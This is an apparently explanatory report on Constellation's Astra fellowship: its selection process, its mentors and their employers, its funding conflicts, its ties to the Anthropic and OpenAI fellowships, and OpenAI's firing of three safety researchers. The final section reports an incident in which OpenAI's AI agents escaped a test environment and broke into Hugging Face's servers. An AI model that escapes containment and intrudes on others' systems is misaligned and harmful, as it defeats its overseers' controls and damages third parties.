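Selection for the strategy stream had three stages. The first was a screening. In the second, mentors could set their own work tests or ask for writing samples while Constellation checked references. The third was an interview. Matching began during selection because an applicant had to satisfy a particular mentor. Empirical fellows, by contrast, settle on a project only after they arrive.

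Constellation planned to choose strategy fellows from roughly three groups:

- People with several years of full-time AI safety work who wanted to take on a neglected problem, such as the concentration of power or AI verification (checking that others keep to agreements about AI).
- Junior people, typically with less than a year of full-time work in the field, whose earlier mentors or research samples could show that they think strategically. Constellation gives MATS alumni as an example.
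- Mid-career professionals from policy, national security, law, academia or the AI industry who already had meaningful exposure to AI safety, for instance through another fellowship.

Constellation considered applicants in the experienced group for an "independent" route, in which fellows have support from Constellation's staff but no mentor. The topics it most wanted these fellows to study included the field's overall strategy, how to prevent a small group from gaining too much power, and how to get governments and AI companies to carry out a strategy.

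Fellows based in the UK can work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, and Constellation considers remote work in rare cases. These fellows miss much of the daily contact in the Berkeley office that Constellation treats as a main benefit of the program.

Astra has no published acceptance rate. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate from a May 2026 forum post that selective full-time programs in the field accept 3% to 10% of applicants. If Astra is in that range, Constellation rejects at least 90% of applicants, and how it weighs each test or reference matters a lot.

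### Does the field lack strategists?

Constellation justifies the strategy stream by saying that AI safety organizations struggle to hire people who combine strategic judgment with initiative. It defines strategic judgment as the ability to interpret trends, work out how things could go wrong and identify what the field most needs. It says even graduates of established programs often lack these traits at the level a full-time job requires. Strategies also need people to carry them out, and Constellation gives the example of Redwood Research, which established AI control as a research agenda, promoted it through talks and conferences, and then advised AI companies on it.

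The only evidence Constellation offers for the shortage is that the organizations it hosts "consistently" report it. It doesn't name them, say how many there are or describe any jobs they failed to fill. These organizations would probably know about a shortage, but Constellation made the claim while advertising a program designed to address it.

Independent surveys support the part about initiative better than the part about strategy. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that organizations struggled most to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations reported that the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Strategists are not on that list, though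 a good chief of staff needs some of the same qualities.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The technical organizations valued research taste, and most expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. This supports Constellation's argument. But organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, which casts doubt on using a coding test as an early filter for the empirical stream.

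For governance jobs, MATS found that the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Employers thought people learned this best by working inside institutions such as congressional offices. Five months in Berkeley can't provide that, even with a mentor from a think tank, so the stream probably suits future researchers, grantmakers and founders better than future officials. But MATS conducted fewer governance interviews than technical ones, and it has not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject held up.

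The interviews give more support to the program's new length. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some instead wanted four-week trials so they could see many more candidates, but those would leave little time for research.

### Newcomers and the value of a good referee

While applications for the third cohort were open, Constellation stated on its program page that applicants needed no prior AI safety experience. But in the strategy call it asked for "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI", and all three groups it had in mind have some background in the field. Even the empirical stream requires basic knowledge. The statement is accurate if experience means a previous job, but a lawyer or official who had never studied AI safety would have had little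 chance in the strategy stream.

Both streams also encourage applicants to name a referee from Constellation's network if they can. A referee who has supervised many AI safety researchers can say how an applicant compares with them. This helps mentors choose well when they have time for only one or two fellows. Employers told MATS that they relied most on having worked with someone or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and that ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

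Capable people who don't know anyone in the network are at a disadvantage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in other fields described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Outsiders can study the risks from AI at home, but finding a referee whom Constellation already knows is much harder. In the empirical stream, Constellation checks references before the work tests, so a weak reference could end an application before the candidate can attempt a realistic task.

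Selecting through the network may also reduce the program's effect. Someone recommended by a well-known AI safety researcher already has what employers value most, and is more likely to find a job without Astra. An equally able outsider might gain far more from the same five months. Choosing the safer, better-connected candidate would raise the share of fellows who get jobs but lower the number who get jobs because of the program.

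Constellation could keep most of the benefit of references by reading them after the work tests. It could also publish the shares of applicants and of fellows who had a referee from the network. If the shares were similar, this objection would be much weaker.

### Who the mentors work for

Constellation's list in November had 45 mentors, 34 for strategy and 11 for empirical research.

| Employer | Stream | Mentors |
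|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Strategy | 13 |
| Safe AI Forum | Strategy | 5 |
| AI Futures Project | Strategy | 4 |
| IAPS | Strategy | 3 |
| RAND | Strategy | 2 |
| acorn | Strategy | 2 |
| Four other organizations and one independent mentor | Strategy | 5 |
| Redwood Research | Empirical | 5 |
| Truthful AI | Empirical | 2 |
| OpenAI | Empirical | 2 |
| Anthropic | Empirical | 1 |
| SecureBio | Empirical | 1 |

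Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research employ 18 of the 45 mentors on the list. Their mentors' share of the fellows could be higher or lower than that, because the list doesn't include how many fellows each mentor took. Constellation told applicants in the strategy call that the research group Forethought was a mentor organization, but no one on the list works there.

The three mentors from OpenAI and Anthropic take part through their companies' own fellowships, and Redwood has five of the remaining eight, partly because Constellation began as a Redwood project. A large share of the empirical fellows therefore probably work on AI control or closely related questions. The fellowship is an excellent place for someone who wants to work on control. Fellows with other interests have only three mentors outside Redwood and the AI companies: Owain Evans and Jan Betley at Truthful AI, and Evan Fields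 at SecureBio.

Three fellows from the first cohort, which was planned for about 20 people, became mentors within three years. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean now mentor for strategy, and Aryan Bhatt mentors at Redwood. Each can train several more people, which is useful because MATS found that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organizations.

### When the funder is also a mentor and an employer

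Coefficient Giving is Constellation's largest known funder, and it could also hire Astra fellows or fund organizations they start. Its role has grown since 2024, when three of its employees were mentors. Its involvement makes sense partly because deciding which problems deserve money, as grantmakers do, is close to what the strategy stream is supposed to teach. Fellows who want to found an organization can also learn early what doubts a funder would have about their plans.

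A fellow who concludes that Coefficient Giving is funding the wrong things may have to say so to a mentor who works there, while taking part in a program it pays for and hoping for a job or grant from it. Some fellows would do this without hesitation, and a good mentor would welcome it, but others would choose a safer topic without anyone outside the program knowing.

The overlap also makes success harder to judge. If Coefficient Giving hires a fellow, Constellation can count another person working in AI safety, and Coefficient Giving can count a good result from its own grant. Even an excellent hire is weaker evidence of wider demand than a job offer from an employer with no stake in the program. MATS also thanks Coefficient Giving for its donations, so the same foundation supports both Astra and its main alternative, which puts it in a good position to compare them.

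Coefficient Giving's connection with Constellation has probably extended to the board. Lucido Data's summary of Constellation's tax filings for 2023 and 2024 lists Eli Rose as an unpaid officer or director. He is very likely the Eli Rose who, according to Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose*, joined the foundation in 2020 and led the team that makes grants to build up the field. The summary gives no job titles, but an unpaid person on such a list is usually a board member.

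Constellation received its largest known grants in 2024. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, placed them in its focus area of "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks, which matches the work of Rose's team. Funders often take board seats to monitor large grants. This can improve oversight, but it can also leave one person responsible both for Constellation's interests and for deciding whether it deserves more money. The filings don't show whether Rose took part in the grant decisions.

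Rose has since left Coefficient Giving. According to MATS's *Benjamin Chang, Eli Rose*, Rose and Chang are founding an AI strategy research organization. Chang is a resident at Constellation and one of Astra's strategy mentors. Constellation's staff page doesn't list board members, so it is unclear whether anyone from the foundation is on the board now.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Constellation also helps run fellowships for two of the companies building the most advanced AI. It manages applications and interviews for the Anthropic Fellows Program and runs the program's Berkeley workspace. Fellows do four months of research under Anthropic employees, mostly using public models and tools.

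In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship with the same start date, end date and application deadline as Astra's third cohort. Applicants send questions to a Constellation email address, and fellows can work at Constellation or remotely. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

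The three company mentors on Astra's list are Joe Benton of Anthropic and Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI. According to a note, they take part through their companies' fellowships, so they may not have supervised any fellows paid by Astra. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI employees mentored Astra fellows directly. Applicants who want a mentor at either company probably now need to apply to that company's own program.

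Anthropic pays its American fellows $3,850 a week, about twice Astra's stipend, and says that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. In a later ad it gave a range of 25% to 50%, perhaps because the rate varied between cohorts. Astra has an advantage for people from abroad because it supports several kinds of visa, while Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows.

The objection that AI safety programs supply staff to AI companies applies more directly here, because Constellation does some of the recruiting itself. Anthropic's later ad shows that the program now includes some fellows who work on capabilities (making models more powerful), which weakens the usual defense that these fellows work on safety. Constellation provides program support only to the safety and security fellows, but the ad doesn't limit its role in applications and interviews to those fellows, so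 it may also be screening candidates for capabilities work.

These partnerships could also make Constellation reluctant to upset the companies. Its staff need good relations with Anthropic and OpenAI to run the company programs, but Astra fellows may want to publish research that embarrasses either company. On the other hand, fellows from all three programs share an office, so an Astra fellow can learn what company researchers are working on without joining a company.

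### OpenAI dismisses two of the mentors

About two weeks after the third cohort began, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, who was not on Astra's list. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that summer in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

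In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and denies sharing company secrets.

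OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

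The effect of the dismissals on fellows is undocumented. The letter doesn't mention the fellowship, and it is unclear whether Korbak or Wang had fellows at the time or, if so, who took over. OpenAI's fellows have no access to internal systems, so their experiments could have continued under another mentor. The remaining mentors may have become more careful about what they discuss with fellows, who are also outsiders. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. On November 22, more than seven weeks after the news broke, Constellation's page still listed Korbak and Wang as mentors from OpenAI.
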